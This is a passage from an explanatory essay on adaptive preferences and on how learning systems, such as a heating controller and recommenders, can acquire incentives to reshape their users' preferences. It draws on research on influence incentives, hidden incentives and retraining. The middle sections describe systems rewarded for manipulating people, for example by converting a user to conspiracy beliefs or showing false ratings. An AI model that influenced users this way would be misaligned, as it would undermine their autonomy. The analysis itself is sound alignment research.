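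The choice matters more when someone must judge whether the year at 21 °C was good for Ruth. If her tastes are fixed, an economist can use a single formula to add up her comfort over a cool year and a warm year and compare the totals. If her preferences changed, her old ones favour 23 °C and her new ones 21 °C. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have clung to fixed preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, find the same problem in AI research, where it is unclear what matching a person's preferences means once those preferences change.

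Von Weizsäcker's solution is to judge sequences of small changes. He assumes that people resist change but, once a change has happened, resist going back. He proves that, under some further conditions, a series of steps, each an improvement by the person's preferences at the time, can never lead back to where it started. He can therefore rank one situation above another if such a series leads from the second to the first.

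Suppose Ruth is fully used to 23 °C and would accept any new temperature for a payment slightly larger than her initial discomfort. Moving her to 21 °C would cost the company just over 4 units. Moving her back once she had adapted would cost just over 4 more, so no round trip could leave her poorer. But if the company lowered the temperature in ten steps of 0.2 °C and let her adapt fully after each, every step would cost only about 0.04 units, or about 0.4 in total. With even smaller steps, the total would be close to zero. On the simple habit equation, all temperatures are therefore equally good in the long run by this standard, and only the money matters. Anyone who thinks some temperatures are worse for Ruth, whatever she gets used to, will need a different standard.

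Stigler and Becker's more reassuring conclusion about addiction is about people who choose what they consume and foresee its effects. It doesn't apply to Ruth either, because she didn't choose 21 °C or know that it might change her.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster thought that some changes of preference should make observers suspicious. He gave the best-known account in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of his 1983 book of the same name. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, keeping the fox from the grapes costs him nothing, because he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them because he was convinced he could not have them, so it is hard to justify the arrangement by appealing to his preferences. Elster calls preferences that people form in this way adaptive preferences. (The term has no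 connection with adaptive comfort, and von Weizsäcker uses it more broadly.)

Elster does not object to people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, which he calls character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, examines several ways in which Elster distinguishes the fox from such people, and finds them all inadequate:

- Elster describes the fox's change as purely causal, but deliberate changes have causes too.
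- He says it happens behind the fox's back. So do most changes of preference, including getting hungry or sleepy, and nobody objects to those.
- He says that a drive produced it, and not a preference about what to prefer. But such higher-order preferences can be the problem. In an example from Marilyn Friedman, a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband wishes she did not mind washing the dishes, and her reluctance seems more truly her own than the wish.

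Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains them. The fox could hardly go on believing the grapes were sour if he knew why he believed it. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way.

By Colburn's standard, ordinary habituation to temperature is probably not covert. Ruth may never have noticed that the room changed her, but if somebody told her, she would most likely still be comfortable at 21 °C. If she had come to believe that warm offices are unhealthy because she couldn't have one, she might give up that belief once somebody explained where it came from.

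### When adapting is reasonable

Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, argues that critics have treated several different processes as one. In resignation, people still want something but no longer see that as a reason to act. In sour grapes, they form a false belief about the thing itself. Breakey defends a third process, named after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which people stop wanting what they are unlikely to get because wanting it makes them unhappy. They may do this deliberately or almost without noticing. Hardly anyone thinks an adult is worse off for having given up a childhood wish to fly, for example. People who adapt in this way avoid disappointment and wasted effort, and others have less power over them.

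Breakey reads many of the most troubling cases in the literature as cases of resignation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought abuse was painful and bad but something women had to put up with. Breakey points out that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse.

Breakey, adopting a test from Bruckner's earlier work, counts an adaptation as reasonable if the person would endorse the preference after examining it. He expects people to endorse adaptations that rest on accurate information and to reject those that rest on mistakes. If the building's boiler cannot heat Ruth's office above 21 °C, learning to like 21 °C is sensible. But if the manager would have raised the temperature for anyone who asked twice, Ruth's adaptation rests on the mistaken belief that her office couldn't be warmer.

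Friedman's example exposes a weakness in the test. The process that produced a preference may also have produced the standards the person uses to endorse it. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* gives another reason for doubt. It argues that some people who adapt reason mistakenly, by changing the meaning of the reasons behind their new preference. Ruth might say that she wants no change because the room is "warm enough", when she has come to use "warm enough" to mean "no colder than usual".

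### The migrants and the constantly cooled

The survey of Chinese migrants only partly fits Elster's account. Lifelong southerners, who were mostly comfortable in cold homes, may resemble the fox. Breakey notes that people easily drop the kind of distaste Elster describes when the thing they could not have becomes available, and southerners who moved north did take to heating quickly. But southerners who had simply put up with the cold would have welcomed heating just as fast. To show sour grapes, researchers would need evidence that southerners without heating criticized it, for example by calling heated rooms stuffy, and stopped once they had it, but the survey included no questions about this.

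The northerners who moved south fit the fable less well, because the fox's change of mind relieved his frustration at once. Their slow improvement looks more like habit or growing skill. It could also be the reasonable adaptation that Breakey defends, since someone who plans to stay in Shanghai has good reason to stop missing radiators. But some could probably have bought better heaters, so it isn't clear that warmth was ever out of their reach.

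The opposite happened to people used to constant cooling, such as the Brazilian students with daily air conditioning. Their preferences expanded to fit what was available. Nobody had excluded them from anything, so the sour-grapes account doesn't apply.

Stigler and Becker's harmful addiction is a closer match, if each hour of cooling reduces the comfort a person can get from a warm room. Their theory suggests testing this with the price of electricity. If heavy users barely reduced their cooling when the price rose, the addiction would be harmful in their sense, and a large reduction would suggest the beneficial kind. The Brazilian study did not vary the price.

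Breakey also thinks it is reasonable to let desires expand towards things one can count on. A taste for constant cooling is then sensible for someone with a reliable supply and a manageable bill, and risky for someone who expects power cuts. Bruckner's test would add a question for the students: would they be content if they learned that daily air conditioning had made them less tolerant of heat? Some might be, especially if they never expect to go without air conditioning.

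### Is satisfaction evidence that a condition is good?

A person's reported well-being can be higher than their circumstances warrant, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* puts the general worry. Applied to Ruth, the argument has three premises:

1. Satisfaction with a condition is evidence that it is good for someone only so far as they would probably be less satisfied if it were bad for them.
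2. When living in a condition produces satisfaction with it, people end up almost as satisfied with bad conditions as with good ones.
3. Living at 21 °C produced Ruth's satisfaction with 21 °C.

Her satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that 21 °C is good for her. Suppose the chance that it is good for her is 50% before she votes. If 90% of people are satisfied with a temperature that is good for them and 30% with one that is bad, her satisfaction raises the chance to 75%. If a year of adaptation leaves 80% satisfied even with a bad temperature, the chance rises only to 53%.

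The premise about evidence assumes that Ruth's good is something other than her satisfaction, which some philosophers deny. According to *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel while leading it, and how they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. On that view, Ruth's contentment at 21 °C needs no discounting, although her months of discomfort count against the change. The view still gives no reason to trust her vote, because a resigned person can vote for no change while feeling cold. It also has trouble explaining why anyone should object to a controller that makes people content with less. Voorhoeve suggests one reason, which is that people have an important interest in having the preferences they want to have. Ruth could be satisfied with her room and still regret that she no longer enjoys warm ones.

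The weakest premise is that people adapt almost equally to good and bad conditions. Adaptation has limits, as the over-cooled American government offices show, and Breakey suggests that these limits may help identify basic needs. If people adapt more easily to harmless conditions than to harmful ones, their satisfaction remains useful evidence. But comfort is a poor guide to harms people cannot feel, such as a gradual effect on health.

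Living in a condition can also make it better for someone. If a person learns to enjoy music through years of listening, it would be odd to treat their enjoyment as weak evidence that music is good for them. Ruth's satisfaction deserves similar weight if it comes from skill or from changes in her body that let her stay warm. The argument for discounting her satisfaction is strongest when adaptation has only lowered her expectations, so the tests that separate these explanations matter.

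Whether 21 °C produced Ruth's satisfaction is partly an empirical question, and without a comparison group the office has little evidence that it did. Even if it did, the same point applies to her original request. If she wanted 23 °C because she grew up in a home at 23 °C, a temperature somebody else had chosen also produced her first vote. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer her old vote to her new one.

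It also doesn't justify ignoring what Ruth wants now. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child, hoping to make a fortune. As an adult she loves the game, and forbidding her to play would harm her however she came to love it. He concludes that adapted preferences are good reasons for respecting what people consent to for themselves, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities others should have. Ruth's vote is a good reason not to raise the temperature in her own office against her wishes, but a poor reason to give the next tenants a heating system that cannot go above 21 °C.

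Agreement among people who adapted to different temperatures is better evidence of which temperature is good for people. The Chinese migrants in both directions agreed that heated homes were more comfortable, and getting used to their first homes cannot explain that agreement. The two groups disagreed about humidity, so either group's satisfaction is weak evidence of whether dry or damp air is better.

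## When changing the person pays

A controller can change what Ruth likes even if its objective doesn't reward the change, because people get used to whatever temperature it provides. An objective that gives a better score for changing Ruth than for serving her as she is is more worrying. That objective contains an influence incentive, and a more capable controller will probably change her more.

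The habit model is simple enough to separate these two situations. In each period, the habit level *h* moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the room temperature *T*, and discomfort is (*T* − *h*)². Setting *a* to 0.5 keeps the arithmetic short, although real people probably adapt more slowly.

### One occupant and no heating bill

Suppose Ruth has the office to herself, her habit level is 23 °C, and the controller only has to minimize her total discomfort. If her votes reveal her habit level exactly, the best policy is to hold the room at 23 °C. Her discomfort is then zero, and her habit level stays at 23 °C. A longer horizon doesn't change the best policy, because a person used to 21 °C would be no easier to satisfy than a person used to 23 °C.

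A controller that has to learn Ruth's habit level can still change it by accident. Suppose the controller starts with an estimate of 21 °C, holds the room at its estimate and corrects half of its error after each period. After one period at 21 °C, Ruth's habit level has fallen from 23 °C to 22 °C and the estimate has risen to 22 °C, so the two match from then on. Someone reading the log might conclude that the controller quickly learned what Ruth liked, but half of the original error disappeared because Ruth changed.

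*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses almost the same equations for people with personal AI assistants. In this model, the assistant's estimate of a user's values and the user's actual values move towards each other. The assistant does not maximize anything, so it has no incentive to influence users. It still holds users back when their circumstances change, because its estimate partly reflects their past values. Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, and find that a constant, strong pull towards the estimate can leave whole groups with values that no longer suit their situation.

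### Two occupants in one room

Now suppose that two people share the room, one used to 21 °C and the other to 25 °C. Their summed discomfort is:

(*T* − 21)² + (*T* − 25)² = 2(*T* − 23)² + 8

The best setting is 23 °C, where the sum is 8. After one period at 23 °C, their habit levels are 22 °C and 24 °C, and the sum has fallen to 2. After another period it is 0.5. The controller has held the same temperature throughout, but anyone who looked only at the votes would conclude that it was learning fast.

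Could a controller have chosen a temperature that brought the two people together faster? Subtracting one person's habit equation from the other's gives the answer:

new gap = (1 − *a*) × old gap

The room temperature cancels out, so the gap falls from 4 °C to 2 °C at any setting. A controller with a long horizon would therefore also hold the room at 23 °C. Its large influence on both people improves its score, but the objective gives it no reason to choose a particular temperature in order to change them.

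A system could have an incentive to change people's preferences if it also assigned them to rooms. In separate rooms at 21 °C and 25 °C, both people would be perfectly comfortable and neither would change. Suppose the second room adds a penalty of 2 units per period. Over one period, separate rooms are better, with a penalty of 2 compared with 8 for sharing. Over six periods, the total is 12 for separate rooms but about 10.7 for sharing, because the two people get used to the same temperature. A system that counted six periods would therefore put them together because sharing changes them.

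### Adding a heating bill

Suppose that Ruth is alone again, that the unheated room would be at 18 °C, and that heating costs 1 unit per period for every degree above that. If the controller holds the room *d* degrees below her habit level, the cost of one period is:

*d*² + (*h* − *d* − 18)

With only one period left, lowering the temperature further stops being worthwhile when 2*d* = 1, so the best setting is 0.5 °C below her habit level.

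With *n* periods left, a cooler room has a further benefit, because it lowers Ruth's habit level by *a* × *d* from the next period onwards. The controller can then lower every later setting by the same amount, so that the room is no further from her habit level than it would otherwise have been. Her later discomfort is unchanged, and each of the remaining *n* − 1 periods costs *a* × *d* less to heat. The total saving is *d*[1 + *a*(*n* − 1)], and the price is *d*² of discomfort now. The difference between them is greatest when:

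*d* = (1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) / 2

When *a* is 0.5, the best setting is 0.5 °C below her habit level for one period, 0.75 °C below for two and 2.75 °C below for ten.

The formula contains two reasons to keep the room cool. The constant, ½, is the compromise between comfort and cost that the controller would make even if Ruth's tastes never changed. The other term, *a*(*n* − 1)/2, is the extra cooling that is worthwhile only because it lowers the cost of satisfying her later. This term is zero if she doesn't adapt or if the controller counts only the current period.

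The derivation assumes that every planned temperature is above 18 °C. Over ten periods, a person who started at 23 °C would reach that limit, after which a lower habit level would save nothing more. The best first setting would then be about 2.1 °C below her habit level instead of 2.75 °C. A plan of four periods stays above the limit, so the formula applies exactly:

| Controller | Degrees below Ruth's habit level | Habit level after four periods | Discomfort | Energy cost | Total cost |
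|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches her habit level | 0 | 23 °C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Counts one period | 0.5 each time | 22 °C | 1 | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Counts all four periods, then stops | 1.25, 1, 0.75, 0.5 | 21.25 °C | 3.4 | 13.25 | 16.6 |
| Looks four periods ahead, every period | 1.25 each time | 20.5 °C | 6.25 | 11.25 | 17.5 |

The controller that counts one period has no influence incentive, yet Ruth's habit level falls by a full degree in four periods. Each period, the controller measures what she likes now and sets the room half a degree below that. Her habit level then falls by a quarter of a degree, and the next compromise starts from that lower level. If this continues, the room reaches 18 °C after 18 periods. The controllers with longer horizons reach the same temperature sooner.

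The last two rows differ because they use different meanings of "horizon". Carroll and colleagues point out that it can be the time until the task ends or how far ahead a system looks each time it acts. A controller with a fixed end date stops shifting Ruth's habits as the end approaches, because the benefits would come after that date. One that always looks four periods ahead doesn't stop. Over these four periods it does no better than the controller that counts only one period, but by the end Ruth is cheaper to heat for.

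### Four conditions

The cases suggest four conditions for an influence incentive that affects what a learning system does:

- People's preferences respond to a choice the system can make. In the shared room the two people changed a great deal, but the gap between them closed at the same rate whatever temperature the controller chose.
- The score includes reactions that come after the change. The controller that counts one period fails this condition.
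- Some preferences are cheaper to satisfy than others. Without a heating bill, Ruth is equally easy to satisfy at every habit level.
- The learner can find a policy that takes advantage of this.

A system can also gain by changing a person into someone who simply gives higher ratings. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in their original state of mind scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the influenced state, the same person scores them at 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, but a system that adds up the scores will keep influencing them until the last step, because being influenced scores 20 in the influenced state and being left alone scores only 5 in the original one. Adding the scores assumes that a point means the same thing in both states, and nothing in the scores supports that assumption.

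In practice, a controller often can't find the policy, which offers some protection. A controller trained on a simulated occupant whose preferred temperature never changes cannot learn that people adapt. To learn this from real logs, it would need data in which the temperature varied and the same people stayed long enough to get used to it. But a controller that can't learn to use the incentive could still, once installed, cause the same gradual drift in preferences as the one-period controller.

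### A second lever

Suppose the controller also has a display panel that rates the room, like the screen in the Chongqing experiment. Suppose too that, in winter, Ruth votes as if her habit level were half a degree lower while she can see the word "Good". The controller can then hold the room 1 °C below her real habit level and get the same votes as it did at 0.5 °C below. It saves half a unit of energy in every period, and because the room is cooler, her habit level falls twice as fast.

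Here a controller that counts only one period has an incentive to influence Ruth, because the panel works within the period in which the controller uses it and the reward comes immediately. When the influence works quickly, the reactions that "come after the change" may come only seconds later.

A panel can also create an incentive in cases where temperature could not. In the shared room, personal screens could make the person used to 25 °C vote as if 24.5 °C were ideal, and the person used to 21 °C vote as if 21.5 °C were. The gap between their votes would shrink from 4 °C to 3 °C, and their total discomfort at 23 °C would fall from 8 to 4.5.

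The score doesn't account for whether a message is true. If an honest rating and a false one have the same effect on votes, they score the same, and if the false one works better, the controller will learn to show it. By Bowles's definition, a message like this changes a belief and not a preference, but the score treats both kinds of change alike. Designers therefore need to check each thing the controller can change separately, including the timing of the questionnaire, because people who have just come in from the cold will probably rate a cool room more favorably.

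### Writing changing preferences into the model

Reinforcement learning's standard model, the Markov decision process, cannot describe all of this clearly because it has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues propose a dynamic-reward version that adds a set of possible "cognitive states", written θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person judges an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each one has its own reward function *R*θ, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another.

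In the office, the state is the room and the weather, θ is Ruth's habit level and her beliefs about the room, and the actions are the settings and the panel's messages. The same temperature can have a different reward in October than in March. Kanwal and Tran use a related model with several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, whereas the habit model has only one layer.

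Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to decide whose judgement counts, and there are at least eight candidates. The controllers in the table above use what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward, in which the person judges each period by their preferences at the time. This is a natural choice for any system that learns from votes or clicks as they arrive, but it rewards the system for making people easy to satisfy.

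The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some anyway, he scores the first step at −100, but he becomes a believer and scores each later step at +100. Over three or more steps, the policy with the highest total real-time reward converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings in which one action changes the person permanently and nothing is random. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, however small, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from making the change occurs once, while the gain recurs at every step. If changing someone loses 100 points and then gains a tenth of a point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem does not strictly cover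 Ruth, whose habit level can move back up, but the same accumulation of small gains produces her 2.75 °C.

### Side effects and incentives

To determine whether a system influences someone, Carroll and colleagues compare its policy with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if their reward function develops differently than it would have under inaction. The objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

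This definition counts side effects. If inaction means leaving the heating off, even the controller that holds the room at 23 °C counts as influencing Ruth, because she would get used to 18 °C in an unheated office. Yet this is the only controller that leaves her preferences unchanged. Inaction is a poor baseline for a heating system because an unheated room also changes people's preferences.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define a narrower concept, the instrumental control incentive, which excludes side effects. They draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and special nodes for the system's decision and its reward. To test a variable such as Ruth's habit level, they take an optimal policy and change only that variable, to the value a different decision would have produced. If this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy, the system has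 an instrumental control incentive on the variable, meaning that controlling it is a means of getting reward.

They also prove that an incentive of this kind is possible if and only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. In their example, a recommender chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and the opinions affect clicks. The path runs through the opinions, so the recommender may have an incentive to change them, for instance by making users more emotional and therefore more predictable.

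The theory covers one decision at a time, so to apply it to the office, suppose that the controller is choosing the first setting and will respond optimally in every later period. The results are as follows:

- For Ruth without a heating bill, later discomfort is zero whatever her habit level, so there is no incentive.
- In the shared room, later discomfort depends only on the gap, and the first setting cannot affect the gap. Again there is no incentive.
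- With a heating bill and *n* periods left, each degree off her habit level saves *n* − 1 units later, so there is an incentive.
- With a bill and only one period left, no path leads through her later habit level to a reward that counts, so there is none.

A diagram alone would not distinguish these cases, because the diagram for Ruth without a bill also has a path from the setting through her habit level to later discomfort. That path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, which matters a lot when the answer ranges from 0.75 °C to 2.75 °C.

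The diagrams are more useful for redesigning an objective. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. Changing the user's opinions then brings no extra reward. The equivalent for the office would be a fixed model of Ruth's votes from October. The controller would keep the room at 22.5 °C, half a degree below her October favourite, and her habit level would settle there instead of following the room down to 18 °C. This removes the incentive and also limits the drift, because the controller no longer measures a new starting point in every period. However, it is difficult to predict what the original user would have done if the model's data come from people whom earlier recommendations had already changed. The model would also not reflect any change of mind Ruth had for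 reasons of her own.

Which definition is better depends on its purpose. The narrower one identifies what a designer could fix by changing the objective. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader one because people usually ignore side effects on the assumption that they are milder than deliberate influence, but in many real settings they may be at least as strong. The one-period controller supports their view, since it takes Ruth to 18 °C even though it has no incentive to change her habits.

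### Incentives that stay hidden

Designers can also leave an incentive in place and use a learner that does not respond to it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how reliable this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own incoming data, such as when a recommender changes its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. An incentive is present if causing the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. A learner may also fail to act on an incentive that is not hidden, because it lacks data or capacity, or by chance.

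In their test, a program repeatedly chooses to "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current reward and adds a full point to the next one. The program's discount factor is zero, so only the present reward counts and it should always defect. Defecting is the intended behaviour because cooperating represents a sacrifice made to change future conditions, like making Ruth cold now so that she is cheaper to heat later.

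Simple learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With it, large populations often learned to cooperate. No individual program took the future into account, but those that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the benefits, so the selection step kept them.

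Q-learning sometimes failed without any selection. In three of five runs, a program with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A program that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one step earlier, so its records show good rewards alongside cooperation, and its estimate of the present action's value includes the effect of the past one. The same error could occur in a heating controller that has kept an office cool for months, because its log shows cool settings together with few complaints. It may then predict few complaints from cool settings in general, although there are few here because people have got used to the cool office.

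Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of any sacrifice goes to another learner. In an office building, this could mean moving the controllers to different floors every month. In their tests, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20% with a population of ten and selection after every step.

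It did not work well in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article always increased their interest in similar articles, and users came back more or less often depending on whether they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, and both the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained this way caused more change, but only above 60% accuracy. Because the researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, the experiment is not evidence that real readers change in this way. It does show that developers can greatly alter how much a system changes its users by choosing a different training method, even if the objective stays the same.

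### What a shorter horizon does

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon makes influence less likely. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by distinguishing three effects of lengthening the horizon. First, more kinds of influence become possible, because a system trained only on five steps cannot learn a ten-step manipulation. Second, influence that lowers reward at first but raises it later becomes worthwhile, as with Bob. Third, influence that raises reward at first but lowers it later stops being worthwhile. For example, misleading headlines get clicks today but drive readers away later, so a recommender with a one-step horizon will use them, while one with a longer horizon may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

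All three effects can occur in a single case. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. The influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and not worthwhile again from sixteen onwards. A developer who tested the system only at horizons of five and twenty steps would miss the problem.

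When people habituate slowly to temperature, a short planning horizon removes the controller's incentive to change their preferences, because the benefit always comes later than the discomfort. Ruth's preferences would still drift, because she adapts to any temperature below her favourite, whatever the reason for it. A short horizon would also stop the controller from preheating an empty office, which is a drawback.

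*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep some of this foresight. The developers train a system on the reward for its next action alone, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. A building manager could approve of heating the office at 7 a.m., and the controller would learn to do it without any later votes entering its training. The incentive to change people would then depend on what the manager approves. If the manager approved of getting staff used to the cold, the controller would learn to do that too.

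### How retraining can restore a long horizon

Most systems that learn from people are retrained regularly, and it matters whether the data cover immediate or long-term results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed systems whose predictions affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. They studied what happens when developers repeatedly fit a model to data collected while the previous model was in use. If the model's effect on the data is weak enough, and the loss (the measure of error) meets certain mathematical conditions, the process reaches a stable point, where retraining returns the same model.

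The stable point that retraining reaches may not have the lowest error. In the paper's biased-coin example, the model's prediction affects the coin. If the coin's own bias and the strength of the prediction's effect are both set to 0.2 for illustration, retraining settles on 0.25 for the model's one parameter, but the error is lowest at 0.33. This happens because each new model is fitted to the existing data without accounting for how it will change the next data. Retraining on immediate results therefore doesn't generally make a system optimize for long-term results.

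It also doesn't guarantee that people stop changing. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, but Ruth complains at 21 °C in October and doesn't a year later. If the controller waited for her to adapt fully between updates, each update would lower the setting by half a degree, and it would find no stable point before reaching 18 °C.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) gives a more hopeful analysis of systems with strong influence. It finds that retraining tends towards whatever part of the outcomes does not depend on the model, even if that part is weak. In the habit model, Ruth's favourite temperature has no such fixed component. Suppose instead that her habit level also moves a quarter of the way back towards 22 °C in each period. The one-period controller would then stop lowering the room temperature at 20.5 °C, with her habit level at 21 °C,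 because the pull towards 22 °C would exactly offset the effect of the cool room. In the climate chamber studies, people from different climates chose similar temperatures, which suggests that real people may have a fixed component of this kind.

The outcome is different when the data cover long-term results. Suppose a simple system that does no planning predicts the total cost of the next ten periods for each possible setting and picks the lowest. Its first log comes from a controller that held the room about half a degree below Ruth's habit level, with small random variations. In that log, cooler settings are followed by nine periods of cheaper heating, so accurate predictions include the saving. After one round of training, the system will choose 2.75 °C below her habit level, exactly as a controller with a ten-period horizon would (as long as the room stays above 18 °C).

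In more complicated problems, this takes several rounds. The predictions describe what happens if the old policy continues after the present choice, so choosing the option with the best prediction improves on the old policy by one step. The improved policy produces new data, which the next round uses to improve the policy again. Carroll and colleagues argue that, with accurate enough predictions, the process converges to the policy that full reinforcement learning would have found. Their example is YouTube's system from around 2016, which chose videos one at a time by their predicted effect on how long the user would keep watching in that session. Its effective horizon was therefore probably closer to a whole session than to one video.

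Real systems may fall well short of this limit because long-term prediction is hard, users change for other reasons, and platforms filter and reorder what the model selects. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied how much these obstacles reduce a system's ability to influence people.

Retraining can also introduce a reward that nobody wrote down. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained a small language model on earlier generations' outputs that had passed a check. Within five generations, it solved more than twice as many planning problems as the original. Selecting the outputs worked like a reward for passing the check. When users choose which of a chatbot's answers to keep or share, their choices become the reward for the next model. The developers may then have no explicit objective to check for an incentive to influence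 users.

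## What learning systems have been found to do

The calculations for Ruth's office show what an objective would reward if people adapted in a certain way, not that any real controller behaves like this. Researchers would need different evidence to establish whether a real system changes people and whether it does so because the change improves its score.

| What researchers compare | What it can show | What it leaves open |
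|---|---|---|
| People assigned at random to have the system or not | Whether the system changes people | Whether the change improves its score |
| Systems trained with different rewards, on simulated people | Whether a reward teaches the system to influence people | Whether real people would respond in the same way |
| A deployed system before and after a change in its reward | Whether the reward changed the system's behaviour | Whether its users changed |
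| People who meet a system that researchers told to influence them, and people who don't | How far such a system can move people | Whether ordinary training would lead it to try |

Researchers could answer both questions at once by training two versions of a system that differ only in whether people's later reactions count, and randomly assigning real people to them. None of the studies below did this.

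### Thermostats that learn from overrides

Many learning thermostats treat an override as a sign of discomfort. *Adaptive thermostat preference learning using behaviour nudging and multi-armed bandits* (2026) describes a trial of this approach in an occupied university building in Ottawa. A multi-armed bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options, in this case temperature settings, and gradually favours those with the best record. According to *Comfort speaks in more than one way*, an article by BrainBox AI, whose founder co-wrote the paper, the system makes a small change to the temperature and waits. The change counts as a win if energy use falls and nobody touches the thermostat, and as a loss if somebody overrides it. In one zone, where people accepted slightly lower winter temperatures, the system saved up to 12.7% of the energy. In another, where people preferred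 more warmth, it kept the room warmer.

In the second zone, people could stop the system from cooling their room by using the thermostat. Results from the first zone are harder to interpret because the scoring counts a lack of response as consent.

A standard bandit also assumes that each option has a fixed chance of success. Suppose that at 20 °C the chance of a day without an override rises steadily from 70% in the first week to 90% in the tenth. The bandit would record an average of about 80% and become more confident in that figure. It would not record why overrides had become rarer. Like the one-period controller in Ruth's office, it is not rewarded for getting people used to the cold, but it could still do so if it tried a slightly lower setting after every spell without overrides.

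Some of the same company's researchers had earlier developed another algorithm that learned from overrides. In *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning*, Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues (2024) tested it on simulated occupants in a simulated building, and it quickly learned the preferences of every type of occupant. The researchers had written these preferences themselves, so they could check what the algorithm learned against known answers, which were not available in Ottawa.

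Overrides are also an imprecise guide to what people want at the time. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) analysed records from about 27,000 smart thermostats, concentrating on homes with one occupant. Fewer than half of the manual changes followed a scheduled change by the thermostat. In many other cases, people seem to have been correcting their own earlier choice as they searched for a comfortable setting. The study links this to a finding that about 30% of people wrongly think a thermostat works like a valve, with a higher setting heating the room faster. Someone who turns the dial to 25 °C may only want to reach 21 °C quickly, in which case a controller that learned from the first adjustment would learn a temperature the person was about to change.

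### Small changes that people may not notice

Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes a feature of its widely sold Nest thermostats that changes a household's temperature schedule by a fraction of a degree a day, up to a typical total of about 1 °C. Google hopes that people will never notice these adjustments, although households choose whether to switch the feature on and can see each change in an app. The thermostat waits until the household has experienced a new temperature before it makes another change, and it learns from any override.

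The thermostat bases these changes on how people have adjusted the temperature over the past few months. If a household kept the new schedule and enabled the feature again the following winter, the second round of changes would start from that schedule. The thermostat's record of the household's preferences would then include temperatures that came from its own earlier changes.

People seem to resist slow changes less. *Nudgeable, to a Degree* (Nelson-Poteet, 2025) cites two experiments, by Brown and others and by Somasundaram and others, in which people kept to the default temperature most when it changed gradually. In Brown's experiment, people overrode extreme defaults so often that the savings disappeared. Habituation could explain why people override slow changes less often, but they may also just not notice them.

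Nelson-Poteet's own experiment changed the default temperature in 566 dormitory rooms at the University of Delaware and varied how often the thermostat returned to it. Every version of the default affected the temperatures residents chose. In a later survey, residents mentioned the effort of changing the temperature again after each reset and concern for other people's comfort. Some had kept the default because they did not believe they could change it, and a bandit algorithm would have recorded those rooms as successes. A second experiment found that more efficient heating setpoints cut the winter energy use of the rooms' heating units by 28%, and that resetting the default every week saved a further 9%. These savings give building managers a strong reason to use defaults whether or not residents come to like them.

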